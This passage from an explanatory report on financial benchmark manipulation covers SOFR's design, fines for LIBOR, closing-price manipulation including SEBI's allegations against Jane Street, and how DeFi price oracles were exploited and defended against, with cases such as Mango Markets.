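But there were still too few loans. In July 2017 the FCA's chief executive indicated that SONIA, a measure of overnight borrowing in sterling, would replace sterling LIBOR, and the United States was planning a similar move (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, *A Mechanism for LIBOR*). The Bank of England widened SONIA's coverage in 2018, raising the value of the transactions behind it from less than £15 billion to an average of £50 billion a day.

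The American replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR. It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds in the repo market. In a repo, the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day, for slightly more. The difference is the interest. If the borrower fails to pay, the lender can keep the bond.

According to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*, SOFR is the volume-weighted median of these transactions. To calculate it, the bank puts all the loans in order of their interest rate and finds the rate on the middle dollar. Suppose the day's loans total $100 billion:

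| Interest rate | Amount lent | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.28% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 4.30% | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 4.31% | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 4.33% | $15 billion | $95 billion |
| 4.40% | $5 billion | $100 billion |

The middle dollar is the fiftieth billion, so the published rate is 4.31 percent. An extra loan of $1 billion at 10 percent would not change it. To raise it to 4.33 percent, someone would have to add more than $60 billion of loans at that rate or above. Moving the median takes less lending when the middle dollar is close to a step in the table, but the published rate then moves only as far as the next step.

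The real market is much larger than the one in the example. Each day's SOFR is typically based on well over $1 trillion of loans, at least a thousand times the daily three-month borrowing of about $1 billion that Duffie and Stein found in one firm's records. The New York Fed publishes the volume every day, along with the rates at several percentiles, so outsiders can see how much trading the benchmark is based on.

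The New York Fed has also adjusted which loans count. Lenders sometimes accept an unusually low rate to obtain a particular bond, and the rates on those loans reflect demand for the bond more than the cost of cash. In the market segment where this occurs, the bank's *Operating Policy* provides for removing a constant 20 percent of volume, starting from the lowest rates. Finadium's *NY Fed details SOFR modifications for DvP repo* reports that the bank also decided to exclude trades between affiliated institutions in that segment. These trades are the cheapest to arrange at an artificial price, because one affiliate's loss is the other's gain.

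SOFR gained this robustness by measuring something different from LIBOR, the cost of overnight loans backed by government bonds. These loans carry little bank credit risk, so a bank that lends at SOFR plus a margin loses the protection LIBOR gave it against a rise in its own funding costs. Because SOFR is an overnight rate, the New York Fed calculates averages for longer periods from past values, whereas three-month LIBOR was known at the start of the three months.

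### Could fines have saved LIBOR?

Coulter and colleagues proposed a way to keep LIBOR as a measure of unsecured bank borrowing while making it more expensive to manipulate. The administrator would calculate the rate from actual loans. It would then ask each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others, and use the answers only to decide whom to fine.

To make honesty each bank's best choice, the administrator draws a threshold rate at random after the banks have replied. If the threshold is at or above the rate a bank stated, the bank may have to lend at the threshold. Suppose a bank would really lend at 3.00 percent. If it says 3.10 and the threshold is 3.05, it misses a profitable loan. If it says 2.90 and the threshold is 2.95, it may have to lend at a loss. The money goes to the administrator, which repays it only if the bank in question would have repaid a similar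 loan. According to the paper, Australia and Israel have used comparable rules to make banks stand behind their stated rates.

The administrator combines these answers with other banks' loans to form a comparison rate for each bank, leaving out everything that bank said or did. The fine grows with the square of the distance between the bank's own borrowing rate and the comparison rate. In the model, manipulation then shifts LIBOR by

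*R* / [*nT*(*δ* + *a*)],

where *R* is the banks' average outside stake, *n* the number of banks, *T* the number of loans each bank takes, *δ* the cost of borrowing away from the market rate and *a* the severity of the fine. If the fine is as severe as the market cost, the distortion halves. The administrator should always set the fine as high as the law allows. For the same total number of loans, it is also better to have more banks than more loans per bank, because the banks' opposing stakes tend to cancel out.

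Under this design, the fine depends on the size of the deviation, so nobody has to prove what a trader believed, which proved so difficult in the British trials. But honest banks pay fines too, because ordinary borrowing rates also vary around the comparison rate. The authors suggest returning the money so that the average fine is zero.

The fines reduce manipulation but don't eliminate it, and collusion remains possible. Two banks with similar stakes could lend to each other at artificial rates. If they dealt with each other repeatedly, they could also slightly misstate their answers to lower each other's fines. The model assumes that every bank knows the market rates at which the others can borrow, which is a strong assumption for a market with only a few dozen loans a day. Nobody tried the idea on LIBOR before it ended.

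### Formula, fines and publicity

Benchmarks got new rules as well as new formulas. In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They cover governance, the quality of the data and method, and accountability. Under them, a benchmark should suit the size and liquidity of the market it measures and draw on observable transactions between independent parties. The principles are still the common standard, and the New York Fed (2026) issued a statement of compliance with them in July 2026.

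In Britain, the FCA began to regulate LIBOR in April 2013 and seven more benchmarks, including the currency fix and the ICE Swap Rate, in April 2015. Administrators need the FCA's authorisation and must have an oversight committee, keep records and look for suspicious activity. Since July 2016, manipulating a regulated benchmark has also been a civil offence. The European Union has its own benchmark regulation. General rules like these are useful because they don't depend on one formula, and the FCA has pointed out that the earlier failures involved benchmarks with quite different methods.

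These influences are easiest to separate in the currency fix because the events came at different times. Bloomberg reported the collusion in June 2013, 20 months before the longer window took effect. Over the three months after the report, spreads during the fix narrowed by about a tenth in the pound and the Australian dollar, relative to spreads earlier in the day. The dealers that regulators later fined traded about a fifth less around the fix, while other large dealers shifted some of their trading from the minutes before the fix into the fix itself. These changes came under the old formula and before any fines. Publicity and the investigations that followed it seem to have changed conduct more than the longer window did, at least on the measures available. Ysusi and colleagues judged that the 2015 rules on their own had a negligible effect on the fix.

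For the ICE Swap Rate, the effects of the new formula and the new rules cannot be separated because both took effect together. The control group helps rule out general market trends, but it cannot show which of the two changes mattered. Interviews with 38 firms did not settle the question either. Most credited the rules, especially the data checks and oversight committees, while some gave more weight to enforcement or to the new formulas.

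Complying with the rules was fairly cheap. Administrators reported set-up costs of about £0.1 million to £1.6 million per benchmark, and three participating firms reported costs of £0.4 million to £2 million a year, including the cost of other regulations. But the rules also made some traders afraid to take part. Firms told the FCA that participants in the daily London auction that sets the silver price had stopped letting clients change their orders during the auction and had cut back trading on their own account, because they feared a revised order might look like manipulation. The auction then had more trouble matching buyers with sellers. On 10 April 2017, the gap between the auction price and the market price grew from 0.008 to 0.8 percent, and the auction stopped for several minutes.

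Ysusi and colleagues concluded that the reforms had helped already liquid markets but may have further reduced trading in thin ones. Penalties raise the fine a manipulator can expect, but if fear of them also drives honest traders away, manipulation would involve smaller trading losses.

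## How are closing and settlement prices pushed, and do closing auctions help?

A share's closing price is its official price at the end of the trading day. Everyone knows in advance when the exchange will set it, and many payments depend on it. Mutual funds value their holdings at closing prices, so the close on the last day of a quarter affects the returns they report and often their managers' bonuses. Options and futures pay out according to a settlement price, which is often a closing price on the day the contract expires. Moving such a price only takes heavy trading for a short time, which traders call "marking the close", and the payment is already fixed by the time the price falls back.

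Brokers may also have a reason to push the closing price. Hillion and Suominen (2004), in *The Manipulation of Closing Prices*, argue that clients judge a broker by comparing the price they got with the close. A broker who bought at a poor price looks better if the share closes higher.

### How common is it?

In *Measuring Closing Price Manipulation* (2011), Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied prosecuted manipulation cases from US and Canadian exchanges. Prices jumped at the end of the day and then reversed, while trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices grew.

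But prosecutions are a poor guide to how often closing prices are manipulated, because regulators miss cases and choose which ones to pursue. Suppose one closing price in 100,000 leads to a prosecution. Manipulators might be moving 1 percent of closing prices and getting caught once in a thousand times, or moving 0.01 percent and getting caught one time in ten. In *Stock Price Manipulation* (2014), the same economists tried to estimate the two rates separately, using linked equations for the chance that someone manipulates a price and the chance that a manipulator is then prosecuted. They estimated that about 1 percent of closing prices were manipulated, often at the end of a month or quarter. The most likely targets were shares with medium to low liquidity, where some investors knew much more than others. The 1 percent figure depends heavily on the model, since nobody can check it against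 the cases that regulators missed.

The best-known evidence on funds comes from *Leaning for the Tape* (2002), by Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues. They found that 80 percent of US equity funds beat the S&P 500 share index on the last trading day of the year, but only 37 percent did so the next trading day. They estimated that managers inflated prices by buying more of the shares they already held, and that this added about 0.5 percent a year for funds that held large companies and well over 2 percent for those that held small ones. The effect was greatest for the funds that stood to attract the most new money from a good result, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

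Later work complicates this account. Hu, McLean and colleagues (2014), in *The Year-End Trading Activities of Institutional Investors*, used records of institutions' daily trades to trace the year-end rise to a lack of selling rather than a burst of buying. Managers may delay sales until January for tax or other reasons. Duong and Meschke (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds*, found that the pattern faded after 2001 as regulators gave it more attention.

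### The Jane Street case

Averaging prices over a longer period should make a closing price harder to move. India used to set each share's closing price at its volume-weighted average price (VWAP) over the last 30 minutes of trading. The country's largest manipulation case concerns an index based on those closing prices.

Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and options on it settled at its closing value. In an interim order of 3 July 2025, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty and the broader Nifty index. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (National Stock Exchange of India, 2025) contains the full order, which covers 21 days between August 2023 and May 2025, all but three of them involving Bank Nifty. SEBI impounded about 48.4 billion rupees (4,843.57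 crore), or $567 million at the time according to The Denver Gazette (2025).

SEBI alleges that the firm traded in two patterns. On 15 days, it allegedly bought bank shares and futures in the morning to support the index, took a much larger bearish position in options, and then sold the shares and futures. In the second pattern, which SEBI calls "extended marking the close", the firm allegedly traded heavily in one direction during the last hour or two of six days to push the index the way that benefited its expiring options. The table shows SEBI's main example of each pattern, with amounts in crore rupees.

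| | Morning purchases, later reversed | Extended marking the close |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 17 January 2024 | 10 July 2024 |
| Trades in shares and futures | Bought 4,370 before noon, then sold | Sold 2,800 between 2:30 and 3:30 p.m. |
| Bearish options position (as an equivalent amount of shares) | 32,115 | 44,154 |
| Options profit that day | 735 | 225 |
| Days alleged | 15 | 6 |
| Options profit on all those days | 3,914 | 930 |

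Only about a fifth of the impounded money therefore comes from the closing pattern.

As with LIBOR, a small market determined payments in a much larger one. On 17 January 2024, turnover in Bank Nifty options, converted to an equivalent amount of shares, was 353 times turnover in the 12 underlying shares and 98 times turnover in the shares and futures combined. About 1.6 million traders dealt in the options that day. Options are popular partly because they are cheap. In SEBI's example, one rupee spent on options the day before they expire gives the same exposure as 100 rupees of shares.

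Over the 18 Bank Nifty days, the firm made 4,474 crore rupees on options and lost 201 crore on same-day trading in the underlying shares and futures. If SEBI is right, the firm gained about 22 rupees for each rupee it lost while moving the index. But the options profit includes whatever the firm would have made anyway, so the true return on any manipulation would be lower. SEBI also picked nearly all of these days from the firm's 30 most profitable in Bank Nifty options, so large profits on them are unsurprising. SEBI acknowledges in its order that profits are no evidence of wrongdoing and bases its case on the trading patterns.

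### The firm's defence

Jane Street denies manipulation. In a letter to staff, it described its trading as "basic index arbitrage", Business Standard reported. Arbitrage means profiting from a gap between two prices for the same thing. If options imply a higher index than the shares do, a trader can buy the shares, bet against the index through options, and gain as the prices converge.

There was such a gap when trading opened on 17 January 2024, with option prices implying an index level about 1.1 percent higher than share prices did, according to *More than arb*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. The gap could explain why the firm bought shares while taking a bearish options position, but not why the options position was 7.3 times as large, since the two sides of an arbitrage should roughly match. A source told Risk.net that the firm was running parallel strategies, so it may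 have combined an arbitrage with a separate bet that the index would fall.

Arbitrage is a less natural explanation for the closing pattern. On 10 July, Jane Street sold shares and futures while its bearish options position was growing. Those sales added to the bet instead of offsetting it, unless the firm was hedging something else. The firm had told SEBI in August 2024 that its trades were meant to manage its overall market exposure.

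The firm also disputes that its trades moved prices. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that the index shares rose when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Some of SEBI's figures fit this account. The order describes a sharp fall in the index late on 10 July, but in its table of index futures the price rose from about 52,283 when the firm began selling to 52,312 when it finished.

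SEBI could reply that the price would have risen further without the sales. To measure the firm's influence, SEBI compared the price of each of the firm's trades with the price of the trade just before and added up the differences. For the morning of 17 January, this attributes a push of about 49,048 index points to the firm's share purchases, and a push of 49,194 points in the other direction to everyone else. The whole index opened at only about 46,600, so these totals can't show how far it would have fallen without the firm. Someone who keeps buying at the asking price builds up a large total even if the price drops back between purchases. The measure shows that the firm traded aggressively, which is relevant to intent, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect.

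Jane Street also says that surveillance reports by the exchange in November 2024 and by SEBI's own staff in December 2024 found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes twelve of SEBI's 21 days but only one of the six with the alleged closing pattern. Three of the six came in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm in February to stop trading this way.

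Professionals were also divided. *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims* reports that most wanted more facts, but that market-makers tended to side with SEBI and bankers tended to accept the arbitrage explanation.

No court or tribunal has decided whether Jane Street manipulated anything. SEBI issued the interim order without hearing the firm first, and the order's findings are provisional. The firm deposited the full sum on 14 July 2025, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), and SEBI lifted the trading ban, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. The appeal so far concerns access to records. Jane Street wants full trading logs, including its counterparties' names, and SEBI's correspondence with the exchange. SEBI says it has shared what it relied on, and that the names are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. It accused the firm of delay, according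 to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and no ruling had appeared by early December.

### How a closing auction works

Many exchanges set the closing price in a call auction. They stop ordinary trading, collect buy and sell orders for several minutes, and then carry out all the trades at one price. This is the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose the orders for a share add up as follows:

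| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| 101 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| 102 | 300 | 1,300 | 300 |

The closing price is 100, because 700 shares can trade at that price. A trader who wants a higher close then adds an order to buy 200 shares at any price. Only 700 shares are for sale at 100, but buyers now want 800 at 101, so the closing price rises to 101. If other traders notice the extra demand and offer 300 more shares at 100, then 1,000 shares can trade at that price and the close returns to 100.

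A closing auction can raise the cost of manipulation in two ways. It gathers orders that would otherwise arrive at different times, so a manipulator has to outweigh more of them. Exchanges also usually publish a provisional price and any surplus of buy or sell orders during the auction, which gives others time to trade against an artificial price. This second protection fails if the manipulator can wait until the last moment, so some exchanges end the auction at a random time.

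### What happened when exchanges introduced them

The Paris stock exchange introduced closing auctions in 1996 for less active shares and in 1998 for the most active. Pagano and Schwartz (2003), in *A Closing Call's Impact on Market Quality at Euronext Paris*, found that trading became cheaper and closing prices more accurate. Hillion and Suominen had studied the same exchange before the change and found a burst of trading and volatility in the last minute of the day. In their model, a closing auction reduces manipulation. These results are encouraging, but more accurate prices are only indirect evidence of less manipulation, since an auction can also improve accuracy by helping honest traders find one another.

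Hong Kong's stock exchange introduced a closing auction in May 2008 with no special limit on how far the price could move. On 9 March 2009, shares in the bank HSBC fell by about a tenth during the auction. The exchange suspended the auction later that month and brought it back in 2016 with price limits and a random closing time. An auction works poorly when a large order arrives too late for anyone to respond, whether or not the trader meant to distort the price.

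Nasdaq already had a closing auction when the New York firm Athena Capital Research manipulated its closing prices, according to a 2014 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The auction price depended partly on prices in ordinary trading just before it. For about six months in 2009, Athena used a program to trade heavily in the last two seconds of almost every trading day, after arranging to take the other side of surplus orders in the auction. Its trades often made up more than 70 percent of the volume in the affected shares during those seconds. Athena could therefore influence the closing price by moving the prices that fed into the auction, even if the auction itself was hard to move. It paid $1 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

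The settlement of VIX derivatives is a more disputed example. The VIX measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate, and the Chicago exchange Cboe calculates it from the prices of S&P 500 options. Contracts on the VIX settle once a month at a value calculated from a morning auction of those options. *Manipulation in the VIX?* (Griffin and Shams, 2018) examined settlements from 2008 to 2015 and found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at the moment of settlement, but only in the options that count towards the VIX, and most in those with the greatest influence on it. There was no such jump for a similar European contract, which settles on an average over half an hour.

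Traders may have had an innocent reason to buy these options at that time, because someone whose VIX contract is about to expire may want to replace it with the options behind the index. Griffin and Shams tested this explanation and found that manipulation fit the details better. For example, the trading didn't follow the existing holdings of each option, as they would have expected from hedgers. Cboe rejected their conclusion, and *Has the VIX Index Been Manipulated?* (Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo, 2019) found that ordinary market factors could account for the settlement values. Griffin and Shams could not see who had placed the orders, so their case rests on trading patterns rather than on anyone's positions or messages. Even so, the European comparison suggests that settling by an auction in thinly traded options is riskier than settling on an average.

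### India's new auction

India has moved in the opposite direction, from an average to an auction. Since 3 August 2026, shares with derivatives contracts have had a closing auction from 3:15 to 3:35 p.m., while other shares keep the 30-minute average. Under the rules described in The Pioneer's *Closing auction session for equity cash segment comes into effect* (2026), the auction price must stay within 3 percent of the volume-weighted average price from 3:00 to 3:15. In the last part of the auction, traders can enter only orders that name a price, and order entry ends at a random moment within the final two minutes.

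These rules start from a 15-minute average, which is harder to manipulate than the last two seconds of trading, and their price limit rules out a fall like HSBC's. But the 3 percent limit still leaves a wide range for a trader with a large options position. Bank Nifty futures stayed within a range of about 0.2 percent throughout Jane Street's alleged manipulation on 10 July 2024.

The auction's first day caused confusion. India's two main share indices, the Nifty and the Sensex, include many of the same companies but take their prices from different exchanges. The Nifty closed up 1.6 percent and the Sensex up 0.7 percent (Hindustan Times, *NSE Nifty up 1.6%, BSE Sensex up 0.7%*, 2026). Nine days later, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said the regulator had found no manipulation in the auction (Laransh, *Closing Auction Session*, 2026). On 27 August he said SEBI was not considering any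 changes "right now" (webindia123, *SEBI not seeing any changes to Closing Auction Session right now*, 2026).

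## How were blockchain price oracles exploited, and which defences raised the cost?

India's regulator could impound the profits it disputed because it knew who had made the trades and where the money was. A blockchain lender usually has neither piece of information. It is a program that lends to anonymous borrowers without anyone reviewing the loans, so its price oracle has to be accurate when the program acts.

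### Lending by a program

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services that run as programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank or broker. In a typical lending service, some users deposit assets to earn interest and others borrow those assets against collateral. The program values the collateral at the oracle's price and lends up to a set share of that value.

Suppose users can borrow up to 60 percent of the value of their collateral. A user who deposits 1,000 tokens worth $1 each can borrow $600, and has good reason to repay because the collateral is worth more than the loan. If the oracle wrongly reports a price of $4, the same user can borrow $2,400. When the price returns to $1, the user can keep the $2,400 and abandon tokens worth $1,000. The people whose deposits the program lent out lose the other $1,400.

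A false price in the other direction can also be profitable, because it can force the sale of someone else's collateral. Hernando-Veciana quotes the UK's Financial Conduct Authority as naming oracles among the most significant vulnerabilities in DeFi.

### What flash loans change

Some oracles read their prices from decentralised exchanges, which are also programs. These exchanges often hold a pool of two assets and set the price from the ratio between them, so a large purchase from a small pool moves the price a lot. An attacker once needed enough money to make that purchase.

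A flash loan removes that requirement. It is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. The steps in a transaction either all take effect or none do, so if the borrower has not repaid by the final step, the blockchain cancels the loan and everything done with it. The lender can therefore lend large sums to strangers with no risk of default.

Hernando-Veciana notes that flash loans may make the variable cost of pushing a price negligible. The attacker still has to pay a fee to get a transaction recorded, but this cost is fixed, whether the price moves by 1 percent or 1,000 percent.

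*Common Vulnerabilities*, an overview by the blockchain security firm Sigma Prime, gives the example of Harvest Finance, a DeFi service that lost $24 million in 2020. The attacker used a flash loan to distort a price that Harvest relied on. Harvest had a check meant to stop price deviations of more than 3 percent, but it limited each step and not the total, so the attacker made the money by repeating the cycle.

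A flash loan must be repaid before the transaction ends, so it cannot hold a price in place after that. An oracle can therefore guard against flash loans by ignoring prices from the middle of a transaction. Uniswap's developers have argued that manipulation should again carry variable costs if the oracle uses only the price at the end of each block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain records together. The attacker then has to keep money in the market after the block closes.

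### Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg, the trader in the best-documented case, had enough money not to need a flash loan. On 11 October 2022 he withdrew nearly everything available to lend on Mango Markets, an exchange and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", but two US regulators called it manipulation. Most of the public detail comes from allegations in their civil complaints.

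Mango had its own token, MNGO, which traded at about four cents. Users could trade perpetual futures on it, derivatives with no expiry date whose value follows the token's price. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and put $5 million into each. He then used one account to sell the other a futures position worth about $19 million.

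One account would gain whatever the other lost, so a change in price could not by itself make him richer. But he could lose no more than his $5 million deposit in the selling account, and he could borrow against the gains in the buying account. The outside stake was therefore the other users' money that he could borrow through the buying account.

Mango's oracle averaged the price of MNGO on three exchanges. Eisenberg bought the token on all three within the same half hour. The complaint gives these approximate prices:

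| | Before | Peak on 11 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange | $0.04 | $0.13 |
| Second exchange | $0.04 | $0.45 |
| Third exchange | $0.04 | $0.91 |
| MNGO futures on Mango | $0.04 | $0.54 |

The futures position rose in value from $19 million to more than $200 million. Eisenberg borrowed $114 million against it according to the CFTC, or $116 million according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023). He stopped there because the platform had nothing left to lend. MNGO soon fell to about two cents, so the collateral was worth less than before he began. According to the CFTC's announcement of its case (2023), he then negotiated with Mango's token holders, who governed the platform by vote, and returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million.

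### Why the thin market mattered

Moving the oracle's price seems to have cost Eisenberg much less than the $10 million people often cite, which was the sum he deposited in the two accounts. On the second exchange he paid a little over $75,000 for about a million tokens while the price rose more than tenfold. The SEC counts just over 4.5 million tokens bought across all the exchanges. These would have cost about $4 million even at the day's highest price, and he bought many of them for far less.

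Such a small sum had such a large effect because MNGO was thinly traded. In the first ten days of October, the second exchange handled an average of about 120,000 tokens an hour. The futures position covered 488 million tokens, which was about 4,000 times that hourly volume and close to the 500 million in circulation. Each one-cent rise in the price added about $4.9 million to the value of the buying account.

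LIBOR had a similar imbalance, since trillions of dollars in swaps depended on a few dozen loans a day. But a bank that profited from LIBOR needed other parties to take the opposite side of its contracts. On Mango, Eisenberg took both sides himself, and the program accepted the resulting position as collateral without checking its size against the token's market.

### The court cases

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. He vacated them because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so the Justice Department could try Eisenberg on them again.

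Eisenberg's acquittal depended on whether he had made a false statement. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" committed a user to repay. The judge also found that Eisenberg had not misrepresented his collateral, because the platform had measured its value itself. Courts in the LIBOR trials could examine the rates that banks had submitted, whereas Eisenberg submitted no figure and only changed the price that the program looked up.

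The ruling only partly supports the view, held by some DeFi supporters, that "code is law", meaning that anything a program allows is permissible. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge considered Mango's design relevant to Eisenberg's conduct there, but not to his purchases on the other exchanges. Whether those purchases were lawful depended on their effect on the wider market.

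Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal and filed their arguments on 22 December 2025. They argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also argue that lending by a program is not a special case, because banks use software to approve loans too. The appeal was pending in January 2026, when Eisenberg was serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated offence.

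The regulators' civil suits were still open when Eisenberg was acquitted, according to Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case*. Mango Labs, a company that helped develop the platform, has sued him for $47 million. His lawyers replied that the token holders' vote had settled the matter, as Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* reported. His contract suit against the company appears on the docket of the federal court in Wyoming for January 2026 (Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026)). The platform has closed after its token holders voted in January 2025 to shut it down, according to DL News' *Mango Markets*.

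The law is still unsettled more than three years after the event, and attackers are often anonymous, so a DeFi lender can't rely much on deterrence. Most of the protection has to come from the design of the oracle and the loans.

### Averaging over time

A time-weighted average reduces the effect of a brief price distortion. To move a half-hour average far, an attacker has to push the price to an extreme or hold it away from its normal level for much of the half hour. Holding up an inflated price is expensive in a busy market, because the attacker has to keep buying from traders who sell at that price.

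*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) disputes Uniswap's rule of thumb that the cost of manipulation grows in proportion to the length of the window. For time averages that use the arithmetic mean, the paper concludes that the cost does not grow with the length of the window as people had assumed. In one setting, it found manipulation to be orders of magnitude cheaper than under previously known methods. Time averages can still be useful, but the length of the window is a poor measure of how safe an oracle is, and a designer cannot assume that doubling it doubles the protection.

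Like a plain mean, such an average can also be distorted by a single extreme reading. Sigma Prime notes that the problem is worse when a token trades in only one place or in a small pool, because other traders may be unable to correct the price.

A moderate averaging window might have partly protected Mango. Eisenberg's buying lasted about 20 minutes. If the price had been $0.04 for 40 minutes and $0.54 for the next 20, a one-hour average would have been about $0.21. The actual average would have been lower because the price took time to climb, but it could still have been several times the normal level. To get the full effect, he would have had to support the price for longer, while other MNGO holders had a chance to sell to him.

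Averaging leaves honest users with stale prices. If a token falls steadily from $100 to $80 over half an hour, the half-hour average at the end is still $90. An $85 loan against one token then looks safe, although the token is worth less than the loan. Traders who know the current price can also profit at the expense of a program that is still using the old one.

### Taking the median of several sources

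An oracle that takes the median of several sources is barely affected by an absurd price from any one of them, and an attacker has to influence about half of them to move the result far. Medians are common in DeFi, and Hernando-Veciana names MakerDAO and Tellor as popular oracles that use them. They suit a setting where flash loans make it cheap to move a price far but manipulating each additional price adds a cost. Hernando-Veciana shows this formally by comparing means and medians.

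The protection from using several price feeds depends on the feeds being independent. In 2019, an attacker exploited a token on Synthetix, a platform for tokens that track other assets. The token was meant to follow the price of MKR, another DeFi token. Synthetix priced it using multiple feeds, including some from outside the blockchain, but Sigma Prime explains that most of them were heavily influenced by a single Uniswap pool. The attacker traded in that pool to move the token's price and profited from a position in the token on Synthetix.

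One person can also control many of the sources. Pegnet, another platform for synthetic currencies, collected 50 price reports from the computers that maintained its system. In April 2020 someone with enough computing power supplied 35 of the 50 and raised the recorded value of a holding of synthetic yen from about $11 to $6.7 million. The attacker later described this as a demonstration and destroyed the proceeds. Taking the median could not have prevented the attack, because 70 percent of the reports were false.

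A median would not have protected Mango either. The median of the three peak prices is $0.45, not much below the $0.54 that the futures reached, and even the lowest of the three was more than three times the normal price. The exchanges were separate businesses, but MNGO was thinly traded on all of them, so one person could afford to push up all three prices at once. Each extra source raises the cost of manipulation by roughly the amount needed to move that market, which is little if the market is tiny.

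A median also makes an oracle slower to reflect real price changes. When a price changes on one exchange before the others, the median at first treats the correct new price as an outlier.

### Waiting before acting

A program can also wait before it acts on a new price. Even a short delay defeats an attack that relies on a flash loan, because the borrower has to repay before the program responds. A longer delay gives people time to intervene. MNGO's price rose more than thirteenfold in half an hour, which anyone watching would have noticed. The prosecutors in Eisenberg's case point out that people were able to pause the platform and did so after the money was gone.

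But a delay also creates an opportunity for anyone who knows the current price. Synthetix found trading patterns which suggested that some users were exploiting the lag in its oracle at the expense of the people who had put up the platform's capital. It first introduced a settlement period, during which it adjusted the trader's account for any change in the price. This helped, but users disliked being unable to transfer the tokens involved in the meantime. Synthetix later shortened the lag by moving most of its trading to faster blockchains and an oracle that updated more often.

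Old prices do the most harm in a crash. On 12 March 2020 the cryptocurrency ether fell by about 40 percent. So many people were trying to trade that the fee for recording a transaction rose to roughly 20 times its usual level. The congestion delayed oracle updates for the lending platform Maker, which relied on ether as collateral. When the updates arrived, the program registered a 20 percent fall all at once and liquidated many loans together. Most bidders in the collateral auctions used software that couldn't handle the high fees, and a bid of zero won $8.3 million of ether, according to Sigma Prime. Maker had not chosen this delay, but a deliberate delay also leaves a program acting on old prices when the market is falling fastest.

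In the extreme case, a lending program could use a price that never changes, such as one dollar for USDC, a token designed to be worth that much. No trader could manipulate this price. But USDC fell to $0.88 in March 2023, after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank raised doubts about its backing, and such a program would have kept lending against each token as though it were worth a dollar.

### Limiting what a price can unlock

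Averages, medians and delays are meant to make the price harder to move or slower to take effect. A cap on borrowing reduces what an attacker gains by moving it. If a platform will lend no more than $1 million in total against a token, attackers can take at most $1 million by inflating its price, however high it goes. Duffie and Stein made much the same argument about LIBOR when they called for derivatives to move to a different rate.

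The cap is useful only if it reflects the depth of the market, meaning how much of the token a lender could sell without driving the price down. An oracle reports the price of the latest trade, which may have been small. Sigma Prime gives the example of USDR, a token backed partly by property and meant to be worth a dollar. In October 2023, about $50 million of USDR existed, but the main reserve for exchanging it on the blockchain held only about $12 million. After large trades emptied the reserve, the price dropped to $0.50. A lender that had valued a large holding at a dollar per token could not have recovered that amount. The firm recommends strict volume caps for assets with little liquidity.

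Such a cap would rule out a futures position like the one on Mango, which covered nearly as many tokens as were in circulation. The cap would also have had to apply to the platform as a whole, because one person could get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts anonymously.

Caps are unpopular because they turn away honest borrowers once others have used up the allowance. They are tightest for new or little-traded tokens, whose holders may have few other places to borrow. Setting the right cap is also hard, because market depth measured on a quiet day may disappear in a crisis. In March 2020, when Maker most needed buyers for its collateral, some of its usual bidders stayed out of the auctions because they feared ether would crash again.

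## Is a mean, a median or a trimmed mean the most expensive to push?

DeFi price oracles commonly use medians, while most traditional market benchmarks use some kind of average. Hernando-Veciana's *From Means to Medians* (2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper on costly manipulation, argues that both choices make sense because manipulators face different costs in the two settings.

In the model, the designer first chooses an aggregation rule. A manipulator who knows the rule then finds the cheapest way to move the result by a fixed amount, the Δ in the profit condition. The best rule is the one that makes this minimum cost highest. The LIBOR calculations instead started from a fixed number of false submissions and worked out how far the rate would move.

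### Five inputs at zero

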